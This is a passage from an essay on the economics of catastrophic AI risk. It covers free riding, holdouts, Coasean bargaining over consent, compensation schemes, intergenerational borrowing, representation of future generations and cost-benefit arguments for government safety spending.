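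Real people do not work out the odds that their pledge will be decisive, and experiments with smaller groups are encouraging. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas found in *Early Refund Bonuses Increase Successful Crowdfunding* that refund bonuses worked as well when offered only to early contributors as when offered to everybody. Cason and colleagues report that bonuses can raise the success rate of campaigns by 50% or more and can pay for themselves even after counting the failed campaigns. Tabarrok makes a limited claim in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026), writing that the method can produce "some types of public goods privately". *The Economics of the Asteroid Deflection Problem (Dominant Assurance Contracts)*, a forum post that calls AI safety a public good, complains that nobody is using dominant assurance contracts.

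They have a better chance when there are only a few contributors and each one's decision can determine the outcome. Twenty governments or large charities could sign a contract that takes effect only if all twenty sign, and each would know that its refusal would cancel the deal. Each government would still have to raise its share through taxes, and states can free ride on one another just as people do.

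### Ecuador's offer to leave its oil in the ground

The world once had a chance to pay for this kind of restraint. In 2007 President Rafael Correa of Ecuador offered to leave 846 million barrels of oil, about a fifth of the country's reserves, under Yasuní National Park in the Amazon. In return he asked other countries for at least $3.6 billion, which was half the revenue Ecuador would lose, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity. Nobody disputed Ecuador's right to drill. Less global warming would benefit everyone, and the price was about 50 cents per person worldwide.

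| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Value of the oil at 2007 prices | $7.2 billion |
| Sought over 12 years | $3.6 billion |
| Pledged but not paid by August 2013 | $116 million |
| Received by August 2013 | $13.3 million |

In August 2010, Ecuador and the United Nations agency UNDP set up a trust fund to hold the contributions. The money received was 0.37% of the target, and the total would have been under 4% even if every pledge had been honoured. The value of the oil comes from UNDP (2013), the pledges from Amazon Watch, and the amount received from DW's *Ecuador drops drilling objection*.

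Correa ended the scheme on 15 August 2013 and asked the National Assembly to allow drilling. "The world has failed us," he said. PBS reports that he complained Ecuador had wanted "co-responsibility" for fighting climate change, not charity. The trust fund was to return the donations. Amazon Watch reports that recent polls had shown 90% of Ecuadorians in favour of leaving the oil untouched, but that the country depended on oil for nearly half its export earnings.

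Either free riding or distrust could explain why so little money arrived. Americas Quarterly points out that in 2009 Correa launched plans for a refinery that would need 100,000 barrels a day from the same oilfields. Ecuador had also borrowed more than $9 billion from China since 2009 and kept seeking loans in exchange for future oil. A government that expected Ecuador to drill anyway had no reason to pay, even if it was willing to bear its share. Germany, the offer's largest European donor, also withdrew its support. Imme Scholz of the German Development Institute examines that withdrawal in a reply to Martin's *Ecuador's Yasuní-ITT Initiative*. The case therefore cannot show how much of the shortfall was due to free riding, but it does show that a clear right, a named price, a trusted institution to hold the money and a small number of rich potential buyers were not enough.

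The public would have the same reason for doubt if an AI developer accepted money to delay a model but kept buying chips for the next one.

### Rivals and newcomers

Ecuador could at least promise that nobody else would drill in Yasuní, but a developer that agrees to stop cannot promise that its rivals won't build a similar system and win its customers. If five companies are each about to impose an equal share of the risk, paying one to stop removes at most a fifth of it, and less if the other four speed up.

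Paying the companies one at a time also raises the price. Suppose two developers would each gain 100 if both released a model. If one stops, its customers move to the other, whose gain rises to 160. The public pays the first developer 100 and then has to pay the second 160, for a total of 260. It could instead offer each of them slightly more than 100, on condition that both accept. If either refuses, both release their models and gain only 100 each, so both should accept. But the joint offer covers only the companies that the public knows about at the time.

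Payments can also create more companies to pay. Medema (2016) describes how economists argued at length in the 1970s over two objections to the Coase theorem, called extortion and entry. Extortion means threatening a harm to get paid for not causing it. Entry means payments attract newcomers to the harmful activity.

Suppose five developers would each gain 100 from a training run, and the public sets up a fund of 500 to pay them not to start. A new company can make itself a credible threat for 30 by hiring engineers and renting computers. If the fund splits its money equally among all claimants, newcomers keep arriving until there are 16 claimants in total, each receiving about 31. The original five will not give up 100 for 31, so they start their runs, and the fund has spent its money without stopping the companies it was meant for. The fund could instead pay every claimant 100, but then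 each newcomer profits by 70, so the bill has no limit.

The best reply is that there would be few credible newcomers, because building a frontier model takes scarce chips, engineers and money, far more than a factory needs to pollute. But the payments would also be large. If developers expected compensation on the scale of OpenAI's revenue, reportedly near $70 billion a year, an investor could spend $10 billion on becoming a plausible rival and still make a large profit.

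The public could announce that it will pay only companies that were already training such models on a certain date. Companies would then have no reason to start training just to collect a payment, but a newcomer could still train a model and sell it to the customers that the paid companies gave up. The public would have to pay the newcomer or forbid it to train. A ban would take away newcomers' right to impose the risk, leaving the established companies as the only ones paid not to impose it.

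Existing developers can also practice extortion. If the payment depends on how much risk a developer gives up, a company can gain by planning a more reckless training run than it would have carried out. The public would need to know what the company would have done without the payment, and the company has an incentive to exaggerate how risky that would have been.

Paying only the audited cost of a safeguard avoids much of this, because a newcomer only gets back what it spent and a reckless plan earns no extra profit. But this works only when a safeguard exists. If the only way to avoid the risk is not to train the model, the public has to replace the developer's whole expected profit, and a payment that large attracts other claimants.

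## Holdouts when developers must buy consent

Suppose instead that people hold the right to be free of the risk, under a property rule. A developer that wants to start a training run must then buy the consent of every person it would endanger. Free riding is no longer a problem, because the developer pays and nobody has to contribute to a fund. But any one of eight billion people can stop the run by refusing.

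### Bluffing and refusing in earnest

Suppose a training run would earn a developer 100, and ten neighbours would each accept 6 to bear the risk. They would accept 60 in total, so the run should go ahead. The developer signs up nine of them at 6 each, with payment due only if all ten sign. The tenth can see that the developer would have 46 left and can ask for 45 instead of 6. Every neighbour therefore has a reason to wait and sign last.

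Now suppose the tenth neighbour really would not bear the risk for less than 80. Consent then costs 54 + 80 = 134, more than the run would earn, so it is efficient for her refusal to stop the run. The same is true if she would accept no sum at all, which is quite possible when the risk is large.

*A Behavioral Model of Multilateral Bargaining and Holdout* allows for both strategic sellers, who refuse offers in order to get more, and sincere sellers, who accept any offer that meets a private minimum. A developer cannot easily tell them apart, because both may reject the same offer. Any rule that overrides strategic refusals therefore overrides sincere ones too.

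Sincere refusals alone would probably stop a worldwide deal. Suppose an offer is so generous that each person, deciding independently, has a 99.9% chance of accepting it. The chance that 1,000 people all accept is 37% (0.999^1,000), and for 10,000 people it is about 1 in 22,000. For an even chance that all eight billion people accept, each person's chance of refusing would have to be less than 1 in 11 billion.

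Many more than one person in a thousand might refuse. A quarter of the machine-learning researchers in the AI Impacts survey put the chance of catastrophe from AI at 25% or more. The American in the earlier calculation would take no sum for a risk above 18%, so a researcher who shared her preferences and put the risk at 25% or more would refuse any offer. Other people would refuse on principle.

### Why hidden prices stop a worthwhile deal

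A deal can also fail when everyone has a price and the developer can afford to pay them all. In *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) studied a group that can accept a proposal only if everyone agrees, where each person alone knows how much she would gain or lose. They proved that if one person's value reveals nothing about another's, the chance that the group accepts an efficient proposal falls to zero as the group grows. This happens even in an example where everyone knows that accepting is efficient. Rob (1989) reached a similar result in *Pollution claim settlements under private information*.

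Suppose 1,000 people have minimum prices spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a project is worth 0.75 per person to the developer. The average minimum is close to 0.5, so the project should go ahead, with a gain of about 0.25 per person. The developer asks each person for their minimum and promises to pay it. Someone who would accept 0.2 can claim 0.9. This raises the average claim by only 0.0007, so it is very unlikely to stop the project, and if the project goes ahead, she collects an extra 0.7.

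Everyone else can work this out too, so claims climb towards 1 and the developer, which has only 0.75 per person to spend, gives up. Offering everyone the same payment whatever they claim would remove the reason to lie, but that payment would have to satisfy the person with the highest minimum, so it would also have to be close to 1.

Cleverer rules could discourage exaggeration, for instance by cancelling the project when the claims add up to too much. They must still pay people with low minimums enough that they would gain nothing by claiming high ones. If minimums are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the developer therefore pays, on average, twice each person's true minimum. It breaks even only if payments average no more than 0.75 per person, which means the true minimums must average no more than 0.375 across the cases in which the project goes ahead. One person's minimum is often that low,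 but the average for a hundred people almost never is.

The table shows the highest chance of going ahead that any rules can achieve if everyone may refuse and the developer does not lose money on average.

| People who must agree | Chance that the project is worth doing | Highest chance that it goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 88% | 63% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 21% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | About 1 in 60,000 |

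AI agents would not change these figures, because the calculation already assumes negotiation is free. The obstacle is that people know their own prices and have a reason to misstate them.

When a holdout blocks the deal, the project does not go ahead, so people lose its benefits but are not exposed to its risk. People who expect the next model to help cure cancer will regard a single veto as a disaster, but those who think developers understate the danger may be glad that the deal is hard to make.

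### Where large groups can still agree

*Efficiency and exclusion in collective action allocations* (Dearden 1997) lists the conditions behind the result: people's values are private and independent, they take part voluntarily, the project has to pay for itself, and the group cannot exclude anyone from the outcome. Agreement can become possible again if one of these conditions fails.

An outside subsidy would solve the problem in the example. If it added 0.25 per person to the developer's 0.75, everyone could receive 1 and would accept. National taxpayers could fund this for a town, but a worldwide deal has no outsiders, so a tax to fund the subsidy would fall on the people selling their consent.

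Large groups can also agree when people's values are linked. Pesendorfer (1998), in *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information*, gives the example of factories that emit ozone-depleting chemicals. Scientific findings about those chemicals affect many people's opinions at once, so a person who feels threatened has reason to think others do too. A mediator can use that link to make lying unprofitable.

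Suppose a plant earns 0.75 per neighbour and would harm each of its 1,000 neighbours by either 1 or nothing. The chance of harm depends on the smoke's unknown toxicity, and every chance from 0 to 100% is equally likely. The plant should run if it harms no more than 750 people. The mediator promises a large payment to each person who reports harm, but only if all 1,000 report it. A harmed person thinks it 1,000 times as likely as an unharmed person does that everyone else is harmed. The payment must be about 280 to offset the harm she expects from the plant, but the same promise is worth only about 0.0006 to an unharmed person who lies.

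In a large group, the mediator can therefore get honest answers at almost no extra cost, and the plant runs whenever it should. But most people would find the terms bizarre. If all 1,000 neighbours report harm, the plant stays shut and the mediator owes them about 280,000. If the plant does run, the people it harms receive nothing. They consented only in the sense that they accepted a fair bet before they knew how others would answer. Pesendorfer acknowledges that the mediator, in practice a government, would face large swings in what it pays and receives. He also finds that if the plant's earnings must cover the payments every time, a large group still has some chance of agreeing.

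Cutting off people who don't pay is a more familiar solution. *Efficient Mechanisms for Public Goods with Use Exclusions* (Norman, 2002) shows that a large group can provide something like cable television this way. Suppose the service costs 0.2 per household in a town where households' values for it are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A fee of 0.28 brings in 72% of households and covers the cost. The other 28% go without, although including them would cost nothing. If the town could not cut anyone off, it could collect from each household no more than the lowest value any household might have, which is zero.

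When people sell consent to a harm, sparing those who refuse is the equivalent of exclusion. An airline that cannot buy one owner's consent may be able to fly around her house. In *Mechanism Design for the Environment*, Coase's whole approach requires that the party causing a harm be able to control whom it affects. Someone who pollutes the air or the sea usually lacks that control.

### Which case fits catastrophic AI risk

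A developer cannot exempt people who refuse the deal from the risk, because a catastrophe that kills everyone would kill them too. Denying them the product would not protect them. If the deal requires everyone's consent, one refusal keeps the product from everybody. Otherwise, the people who refuse bear the risk without getting the product.

Linked values seem at first to fit AI better, but they explain only part of a person's price. That part depends on how likely she thinks a catastrophe is, and, as in the ozone example, everyone is estimating the same unknown fact, here the real danger of the system. The other part is what she would want for a given risk, which varies with her age, wealth and feelings about danger, and reveals little about what a stranger would want.

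Pesendorfer's scheme also needs people to treat their own view as evidence about other people's. Experts disagree enormously about AI risk even though they have seen much of the same evidence. A person who thinks the risk is 50% knows that many others think it negligible, and probably concludes that they are mistaken. The designer of the payments would have to know how each participant reasons about the others' views. Hellwig (2021), in *Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences*, calls it highly implausible that a designer would have this information.

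Publishing a good opinion poll would undermine the scheme too. The harmed neighbour's answer helps predict other people's answers only while nobody knows how toxic the smoke is. Once everyone knows how common the worry is, the remaining differences are independent, and Mailath and Postlewaite's result applies again.

Lehrer and Neeman (2000) study that situation in *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*. In their model, friends and neighbours may have similar views, but people know roughly what the whole population thinks, and the rules treat everyone alike. They find that as the group grows, bargaining either changes almost nothing or becomes coercive, violating somebody's rights. They exclude cases in which one unknown factor links everyone's views, so their result does not contradict Pesendorfer's.

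In the plant example, the promised payment grows with the number of people. In a worldwide deal among eight billion people, it would be more than two billion times the harm to each person, and nobody could credibly promise that much. Catastrophic AI risk is therefore much closer to the case in which large groups fail to agree than to either exception.

### Holdouts in experiments and in the oilfields

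Small groups do much better in experiments on the problem, where one participant usually plays a buyer who needs several plots of land and the others play the owners. *An Experimental Study of the Holdout Problem in a Multilateral Bargaining Game* (Cadigan, Schmitt and colleagues, 2009) found that owners often held out and, on average, gained from it. But when there were several rounds of bargaining, nearly all the deals eventually went through. *Land Assembly without Eminent Domain* (DeSantis, McCarter and Winn, 2018) reviewed the earlier laboratory studies and found that an average of 9.8% of purchases failed, with a range from none to 59.4%.

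In *Who's Holding Out?*, Winn and McCarter (2017) found that participants lost 18.8% of the available gains to delay and failed deals, and that much of this loss came from buyers offering too little. Giving buyers the power to force a sale did not reduce the total loss, even with a handful of people and modest stakes. With that power, the loss was 19.4%, because the parties spent money fighting over the price and some buyers took land that its owner valued more than they did.

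Two features of these experiments make them a poor guide to selling consent to catastrophic risk. The experimenters gave every seller a definite value for the land, so nobody had a reason to refuse every price, and the experiments measured only bluffing. The groups were also small, usually with one buyer and a few sellers. Swope, Schmitt and colleagues (2009) found in *The Holdout Problem and Urban Sprawl* that the buyer earned less as the number of sellers rose. Competition between sellers reduced holding out, but this helps only a buyer who can build elsewhere, and an AI developer has no second population to ask for consent.

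Outside the laboratory, owners of shared American oilfields have often failed to agree to combine their operations, even though doing so was generally considered efficient. Lehrer and Neeman cite figures from Gary Libecap and Steven Wiggins showing that as late as 1975, more than a century after oil was discovered in the United States, owners had not fully combined their operations in as many as 60% of the fields in Oklahoma and 80% of those in Texas.

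The purchase of Cheshire, Ohio, described earlier, went better. But the residents moved away from the ash, so the power company bought their houses rather than their consent to continued danger.

### Krier's remedies

Krier expects holdouts and proposes several ways to deal with them. He designed these for disputes such as one over a builder's plan to put an ugly building in a residential street. They are still worth testing here, because his exception for catastrophic risks may not cover a company's accident.

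Krier's main device is a bargaining club. Each homeowner privately enters the least she would accept, and software turns the entries into one offer that the builder can take or leave. If the deal goes through, every homeowner gets the same price. Krier argues that homeowners do best by entering their true minimum, since a false number cannot raise anyone's payment and might prevent the deal.

This is true of most members, but not of the one who enters the highest number. A single price that everyone accepts can be no lower than that number, so she sets the price for everyone and is paid more if she raises her number a little. In the earlier example, where minimums range from 0 to 1, the highest of ten averages 0.91, but the builder can afford only 0.75.

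The builder could avoid this by announcing a price of 0.75 in advance. Nobody could then gain by lying, and everyone's consent would be voluntary. But ten people would all accept only 5.6% of the time, and a hundred people would almost never all accept. If the software ignored the highest entries to bring the price down, the deal would go ahead without the consent of the people who made those entries.

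Krier therefore adds a penalty under which people who repeatedly name very high prices would lose voting weight. Once a person's weight has fallen far enough, the others can approve the deal without her, which is majority rule. The penalty is reasonable for someone who blocks every building in the hope of a payment, but it applies equally to someone who sincerely fears each new AI model. Because she would name a high price every time, she would look exactly like a habitual bluffer and lose her vote.

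He offers a fee as the alternative penalty. Each person would regularly pay a percentage of the price she claims, so an inflated claim soon becomes expensive. At 1% a year, a person who wants $10,000 to bear a risk would pay $100 a year, and one who wants $1 million would pay $10,000. Someone who would refuse any sum would owe an unlimited fee, so she would have to name a price whose fee she could afford, and the developer could then buy her consent at that price. A billionaire with the same fears could afford to keep refusing. Consent would remain formally voluntary, but people would in effect be paying to keep a right they were supposed to hold already.

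DeSantis and colleagues tested a version of this tax in 2018. One buyer wanted four plots, each owned by a different seller who had a private value for it. In ordinary bargaining, buyers completed 50% of the purchases that were worth making. In the tax version, each seller named a price, paid a tax based on it and had to sell if the buyer valued the plots at more than the four prices combined. Buyers then completed 83.3% of the worthwhile purchases, although 94.2% of sellers still named prices above what their plots were worth to them.

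Part of the improvement probably came from the buyers, because a computer played the buyer in the tax version, while human buyers in ordinary bargaining often seem to have become discouraged and given up. The tax was also hard to set. To make honesty the best strategy, each extra dollar of claimed price had to raise the tax by one dollar times the probability of a sale at that price. For a group of honest sellers with typical values, the tax came to three-quarters of what each plot was worth. The experimenters returned the money as bonuses to keep the sellers' earnings up.

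Later results were weaker. DeSantis, McCarter and Winn (2022), in *Laboratory Experiments of Land Assembly Without Eminent Domain*, compared the taxes with a control in which sellers' payments did not depend on the prices they named. Both taxes raised the number of completed purchases, but the effects were statistically insignificant or did not last.

Krier's strongest penalty would make any group that vetoes a project reimburse the people who lose from the veto. Suppose a training run is worth $70 billion to the developer and its customers. Four billion objectors would owe $17.50 each, and a single objector would owe the whole sum. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, this moves the right to the developer, because the public can stop the run only by paying compensation. Objectors would also face the free-rider problem again, since each would prefer that others veto the run and pay.

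### Remedies that leave people free to refuse

A buyer can also offer owners who agree to sell the refund bonuses that Tabarrok proposed for public goods, without overriding anyone. Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) reports an experiment in which several owners had to accept before a sale could go through, and an owner who stayed out could earn more than one who sold. By the second half of the sessions, the bonus had raised the number of sales by 35%, and groups reached the required number of acceptances nearly twice as often.

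The bonus attracts owners who would otherwise wait, but it would not persuade someone who refuses at any price. One such person would still block the deal if an AI developer needed everyone's consent, but the deal would go ahead over her objection if the developer needed only most people's consent.

Another approach relies on people's dislike of lying. *Can Communication Solve the Holdout Problem* reports that people bargaining face to face can capture almost all the available gains from a trade, possibly because they are reluctant to lie to a person they can identify. Its own experiment on a simplified holdout problem suggests that this reluctance can be part of a solution. The AI agents that Krier hopes will make bargaining easy would remove the face-to-face meeting, and people who would be ashamed to exaggerate to a neighbour may not mind if an agent does it for them.

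### What majority rule would cost the minority

Most of the difficulty goes away if individuals have no veto. Hellwig shows that when a very large population shares the cost of a public good equally and nobody may opt out, the group can make the efficient decision. People have no reason to lie about what the good is worth to them, because each person's answer has almost no effect on the result and none on what she pays.

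In the example with minimums from 0 to 1, a developer that needed only a majority could offer everyone 0.5, within its budget of 0.75. About half would accept and the project would go ahead, but the other half would lose 0.25 each on average. Dearden describes Mailath and Postlewaite's finding that majority rule lets large groups escape the veto problem only by taking an extreme amount from the minority. A liability rule would also remove the veto.

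Those losses are limited because nobody in the example has a minimum price above 1. With a risk of extinction, no payment would compensate some people in the minority for being outvoted.

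## Speaking for people not yet born

Even a deal that every living person signed would leave out people not yet born, who may be most of the people with something to lose. Andrew Leigh, an economist and a minister in the Australian government, points out in the Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026) that they cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance, sue for damages or repay the living for protecting them. About 100 billion people have lived so far, and Leigh cites an estimate that a billion billion more could follow for each of them.

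The philosopher Nick Bostrom had described the same gap in economic terms in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). A world government would end free riding among countries, because none of the benefits of its safety spending would go to other countries. But Bostrom points out that even a world government would collect only the benefits that go to people now alive. He thinks the quadrillions who might live later would pay the present generation "astronomical sums" for slightly more care, but "the obvious transaction difficulties" prevent the trade.

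AI agents could not solve this problem by reducing transaction costs. Krier's agents learn what a person wants by talking to her, but an unborn person has no wishes to report or money to offer.

People not yet born cannot receive compensation for extinction. A developer that had to buy consent could put money in a fund for later generations, as Norway does with its oil revenue, but they would receive the money only if the training run turned out safe.

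### Charging the future for present safety

People in the future can also pay people in the present, though this looks impossible. *A World Climate Bank*, a paper on greenhouse gases by the philosopher Broome and the economist Foley, explains how with an analogy of two islands. Factories on Windward Island send smog to Leeward Island. The Leeward Islanders would gladly pay for cleaner air, but the wind is too strong for them to send anything back. However, the Windward Islanders regularly float gifts downwind, so they can cut their smog a little and keep some of the gifts as payment. Both islands can end up better off.

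The living also leave later generations roads, cities and unused natural resources. Broome and Foley propose that a world bank issue long-term bonds to pay for clean energy. The borrowing would raise interest rates and draw money out of ordinary investment, so the living could consume as much as before. Their descendants would inherit fewer roads but a safer climate. Pensions could also compensate the living, because generations overlap. A middle generation could pay its parents larger pensions in return for their restraint, and later collect larger pensions from its own children.

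Economists have tested the idea in models. In *Making Carbon Taxation a Generational Win Win* (2021), Kotlikoff, Kubler and colleagues assumed high climate damage and found that a carbon tax starting at $70 could make every generation almost 5% better off, though only with major redistribution between generations. Their later version, in *Can Today's and Tomorrow's World Uniformly Gain from Carbon Taxation?*, divides the world into regions. In that model, equal gains for everyone would require exceptionally high payments from future people in some regions, but capping the burden on any generation at 10% of its consumption still left everyone at least 4% better off.

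The same method could pay for AI safety. Suppose developers hold the right to impose the risk and want $300 billion to adopt a safeguard, but a country's living citizens value the safeguard at only $200 billion. Those citizens would vote against a tax to buy it. The government could instead sell 30-year bonds at 2% interest above inflation, so that every $100 billion it borrows costs later taxpayers $181 billion.

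| Borrowed | Taxes now | Net gain to the living | Owed in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $300 billion | −$100 billion | Nothing |
| $100 billion | $200 billion | Nothing | $181 billion |
| $300 billion | Nothing | $200 billion | $543 billion |
| $500 billion | A tax cut of $200 billion | $400 billion | $906 billion |

Borrowing a little over $100 billion is enough to win the living round. If the economy also grows by 2% a year, the $543 billion in the third row will be the same share of a year's output as $300 billion is today, about 1% in the United States. Most people would call that cheap for having ancestors who survived. The debt also falls due only if somebody is left to pay it, so the future pays only if it gets the chance to exist. (Lenders who saw a 10% chance of extinction would want about $604 billion instead of $543 billion, to break even on average.)

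When borrowing pays for a safeguard, engineers still build it today, and somebody alive today goes without whatever else they would have made. The future bears the cost only if lenders cut back on investment. If lenders instead cut back on consumption, such as holidays, the living bear the cost, and the bonds only move money among future people. *Public debt and intergenerational ethics* (2021) describes a related worry of two critics, Aaron Maltais and Rob Lawlor, that large-scale borrowing would displace things the living value, such as schools and medical research. The article replies that one country, or a small group of countries, could borrow abroad and spread much of that pressure over the rest of the world.

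### Payment without consent

The last row of the table contains a tax cut that has nothing to do with safety. Future taxpayers would refuse it if they could, but people alive today choose which row to adopt. They also set the interest rate, choose the safeguard and decide whether to spend the money as promised. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner calls such schemes a kind of "intergenerational extortion".

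*Public debt and intergenerational ethics* defends public borrowing without treating it as a bargain between generations. It argues that no negotiation or bribery takes place, since the present generation can simply take what it wants. Future citizens can't consent to the debt, and whether they would consent is a poor test because they might be selfish. The paper instead asks whether the living could justify the debt to them on impartial grounds. It finds that they often could, because later generations will probably be richer, and because countries have long borrowed to fight justified wars whose benefits lasted for generations.

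That is a reasonable defence of debt, but it concedes the point about consent. A Coasean price has authority because either party could have refused it. Here one party sets the price and judges whether it is fair. Broome and Foley also acknowledge the injustice. If you harm someone unjustly every day and she pays you to stop, you are both better off, but the injustice remains. They don't think the living have any right to compensation for polluting less, but they propose it because negotiators have refused for decades to accept a sacrifice.

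### Whose loss the price would measure

A fair price would at least reflect what future people stand to lose, but it is hard to say who those people are. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit described the non-identity problem. Each of us grew from one particular egg and sperm, so if our parents had conceived at a slightly different time, somebody else would have been born. A five-year pause in AI training would change which jobs people take, where they live and whom they marry. After a few generations, almost everyone alive would be someone who would not have been born without the pause.

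This undermines the usual test of a good deal, that it leaves some people better off and nobody worse off. The test compares the same people in two situations. Asheim, Kamaga and Zuber (2022), in *Evaluating Climate Policies by the Pareto Principle*, conclude that the test does not apply to climate policies, because those policies change who will exist. Broome (2018), in *Efficiency and Future Generations*, accepts that common notions of efficiency fail here and offers a new one. In the version he and Foley use, a change is an improvement if some existing people gain, none lose, and the resources left to future people are at least as good as before.

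The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, in a response to *A World Climate Bank*, thinks this brings back the moral argument that Broome and Foley had hoped to avoid. If "at least as good" refers to total resources, each person in a future population three times as large would have a third as much, and might live badly. If it refers to resources per person, somebody has to decide how many people there ought to be. Either way, the living make a moral judgement in place of an agreement by the people affected.

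Suppose an AI disaster leaves its survivors permanently under the control of machines. Their great-grandchildren might have lives that are narrow but worth living. They could not say that the disaster made them worse off, because without it other people would have been born in their place. A developer could use the same argument to deny owing them anything. Most people find that conclusion hard to accept, and Parfit treated it as a problem to solve.

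*Public debt and intergenerational ethics* mentions one way to include future people in the bargain, which is to imagine them as disembodied souls who know that they will be born into whatever future they negotiate. This device can be used to compare two inhabited futures, but not to price extinction, because that price has to include how much the souls would lose by never being born, and the device assumes that they will be.

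Leigh sets out the two main answers. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody. Extinction is then terrible because it kills everyone alive, but the people who would have been born later lose nothing. On the total view, the value of an outcome is the sum of wellbeing in it, so extinction also destroys the value of all the worthwhile lives to come.

The choice changes the price enormously. The table below applies the $1 million average value of a life to a 0.01% risk of extinction. It assumes that about 130 million births a year would otherwise continue forever, and it discounts each future life at a fixed annual rate until it begins, so the future counts as 130 million lives divided by the rate. The last row instead uses one of Bostrom's quadrillion-scale estimates of future lives, with no discount.

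| Weight on future lives | Future lives in present terms | Price of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| None (person-affecting view) | 0 | $0.8 trillion |
| Discounted at 5% a year | 2.6 billion | $1.1 trillion |
| Discounted at 1% a year | 13 billion | $2.1 trillion |
| Discounted at 0.1% a year | 130 billion | $14 trillion |
| Full weight on a quadrillion people | 1 quadrillion | $100,000 trillion |

A 5% discount rate is normal for money, but Leigh points out that applying it to lives makes one person today worth more than 8 billion people 500 years from now. The Stern Review, a British government study of climate change, discounted future lives by 0.1% a year to account for the chance that humanity dies out anyway. Even a one-in-a-billion risk would cost $1 trillion if a quadrillion future people counted fully, compared with $8 million if only living people counted.

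The $1 million is itself a doubtful figure to use here, because nobody has ever paid to improve her chances of being conceived.

On a person-affecting view, a deal over extinction that includes everyone alive leaves nobody out. The total view also counts the lives that extinction would prevent, so on that view the deal omits most of what matters, but no particular person suffers that loss and could claim it. Bargaining can only account for losses that belong to someone, and I doubt that better institutions could change that.

 

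### Who could sign for the unborn

Under the Variation of Trusts Act 1958, judges in England and Wales can already approve changes to a family trust on behalf of unborn beneficiaries, but generally only if the change benefits them. A judge can check this by comparing a future grandchild's share under the old and new terms.

A guardian with similar authority over AI risk could still approve some risky projects. Suppose a training run adds 0.01 percentage points to the chance of extinction, but the resulting model cuts the chance of a species-ending pandemic by 0.02 points. Future people would be more likely to exist, so their guardian should agree. She should refuse if the run would lower their chance of existing in exchange for cures or money that only the living will enjoy. To tell the two cases apart, she would first have to settle the disputed probabilities.

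The existing offices have much less power than that. In Wales, a 2015 Act created a Future Generations Commissioner, appointed by Welsh ministers, who can review what public bodies do and make recommendations. Those bodies must take reasonable steps to follow the recommendations unless they have a good reason not to. In the best-known case, the first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a planned stretch of motorway near Newport. The First Minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled it in 2019, citing its cost and environmental impact. Her objections may have helped, but he could lawfully have approved the road.

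Other offices did not last. Israel's parliament set up a commission for future generations in 2001 and let it lapse after one five-year term. Hungary's parliament elected an ombudsman for future generations in 2008, but by 2012 it had reduced the post to a deputy's job under a general ombudsman. The living appoint and pay these guardians and can abolish their posts. None of the three could sell a right on behalf of the unborn or veto a sale, and a guardian with that power who sold too cheaply would never have to answer to the people she represented.

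AI proxies might seem more independent. *Climate Change, Intergenerational Fairness, and the Promises and Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence* (Hauser, 2025) suggests that an AI system could pursue humanity's long-term interests without the selfishness that biases people. It also describes a 2024 study by Tessler and colleagues in which an AI mediator helped people in citizens' assemblies find common ground on divisive issues. Similar mediators could help the old and the young agree on what to leave future generations.

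But the young are alive and can correct a mediator that misreports them. Hauser says a designer could give a system that speaks for the unborn any interests at all. He considers having it copy the moral views of living people, but a survey of 40 million decisions about whose lives a self-driving car should save found large differences between cultures. An AI proxy would therefore speak for whichever living people wrote its instructions. Hauser also reports that adding AI players to cooperation experiments has not yet raised cooperation much above the level people reach on their own.

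### What the living would already pay for

We can show that governments spend too little on safety without settling how to represent people not yet born. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley make the case from the interests of living Americans, using the same kind of cost-benefit analysis that American agencies use for road safety.

They start with estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord for this century: 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these give about 17%, or 1.85% a decade. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Since the world population is below 9 billion, an American's chance of dying in one over the next decade is about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

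Next they consider a package of precautions, including vaccine research, monitoring of wastewater for new germs, arms control and AI safety research, that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They judge that it would cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7% a year for ten years. About 80% of that benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans alive today, so the package is worth more than it costs even without counting people not yet born. Most of Jones's simulations also support spending on precautions without counting future generations.

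The 0.1-point figure is a judgement, and the package breaks even at a little under 0.08 points if only living Americans are counted. Most of the money would go to preventing pandemics, and Shulman and Thornley allow at most $10 billion for AI. By the same arithmetic, that $10 billion would be worth spending if it cut the risk by about 1 in 50,000, a much lower threshold.

Smaller countries have a weaker case for acting alone. One with a fifth of America's population would count about $130 billion in benefits from the same $400 billion package, so it should not pay for it alone. Shulman and Thornley suggest that nations split the cost of projects too expensive for any one of them. They accept that free riding would remain a problem.

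Shulman and Thornley also warn against asking for more on behalf of the unborn. A government that treated the absence of future generations as an overwhelming moral loss would accept almost any burden on the living for a tiny reduction in the risk. It might raise consumption taxes, cut Social Security, pay researchers to stay out of dangerous fields and build sealed colonies whose residents could restart civilisation. Voters would remove it from office. Shulman and Thornley care about the long-term future themselves, but they think its supporters should commit to the cost-benefit standard in politics and try to persuade their fellow citizens of anything beyond it.

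Persuasion might lead people to give more weight to future generations. In one survey, 23% of people judged human extinction uniquely bad compared with a disaster that killed nearly everyone. The share rose to 50% when researchers prompted people to think about the long term, and to 77% when they also asked people to suppose that future life would be much better. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year for future people, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges, which would save few people alive today but could let humanity recover.

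Shulman and Thornley argue that the extra policies would add little safety anyway, because precautions overlap. Suppose a dangerous germ has a 10% chance of escaping and, if it does, a 10% chance of ending humanity, for a total risk of 1%. Halving either chance lowers the total risk by half a percentage point, but then halving the other lowers it by only a quarter of a point more.

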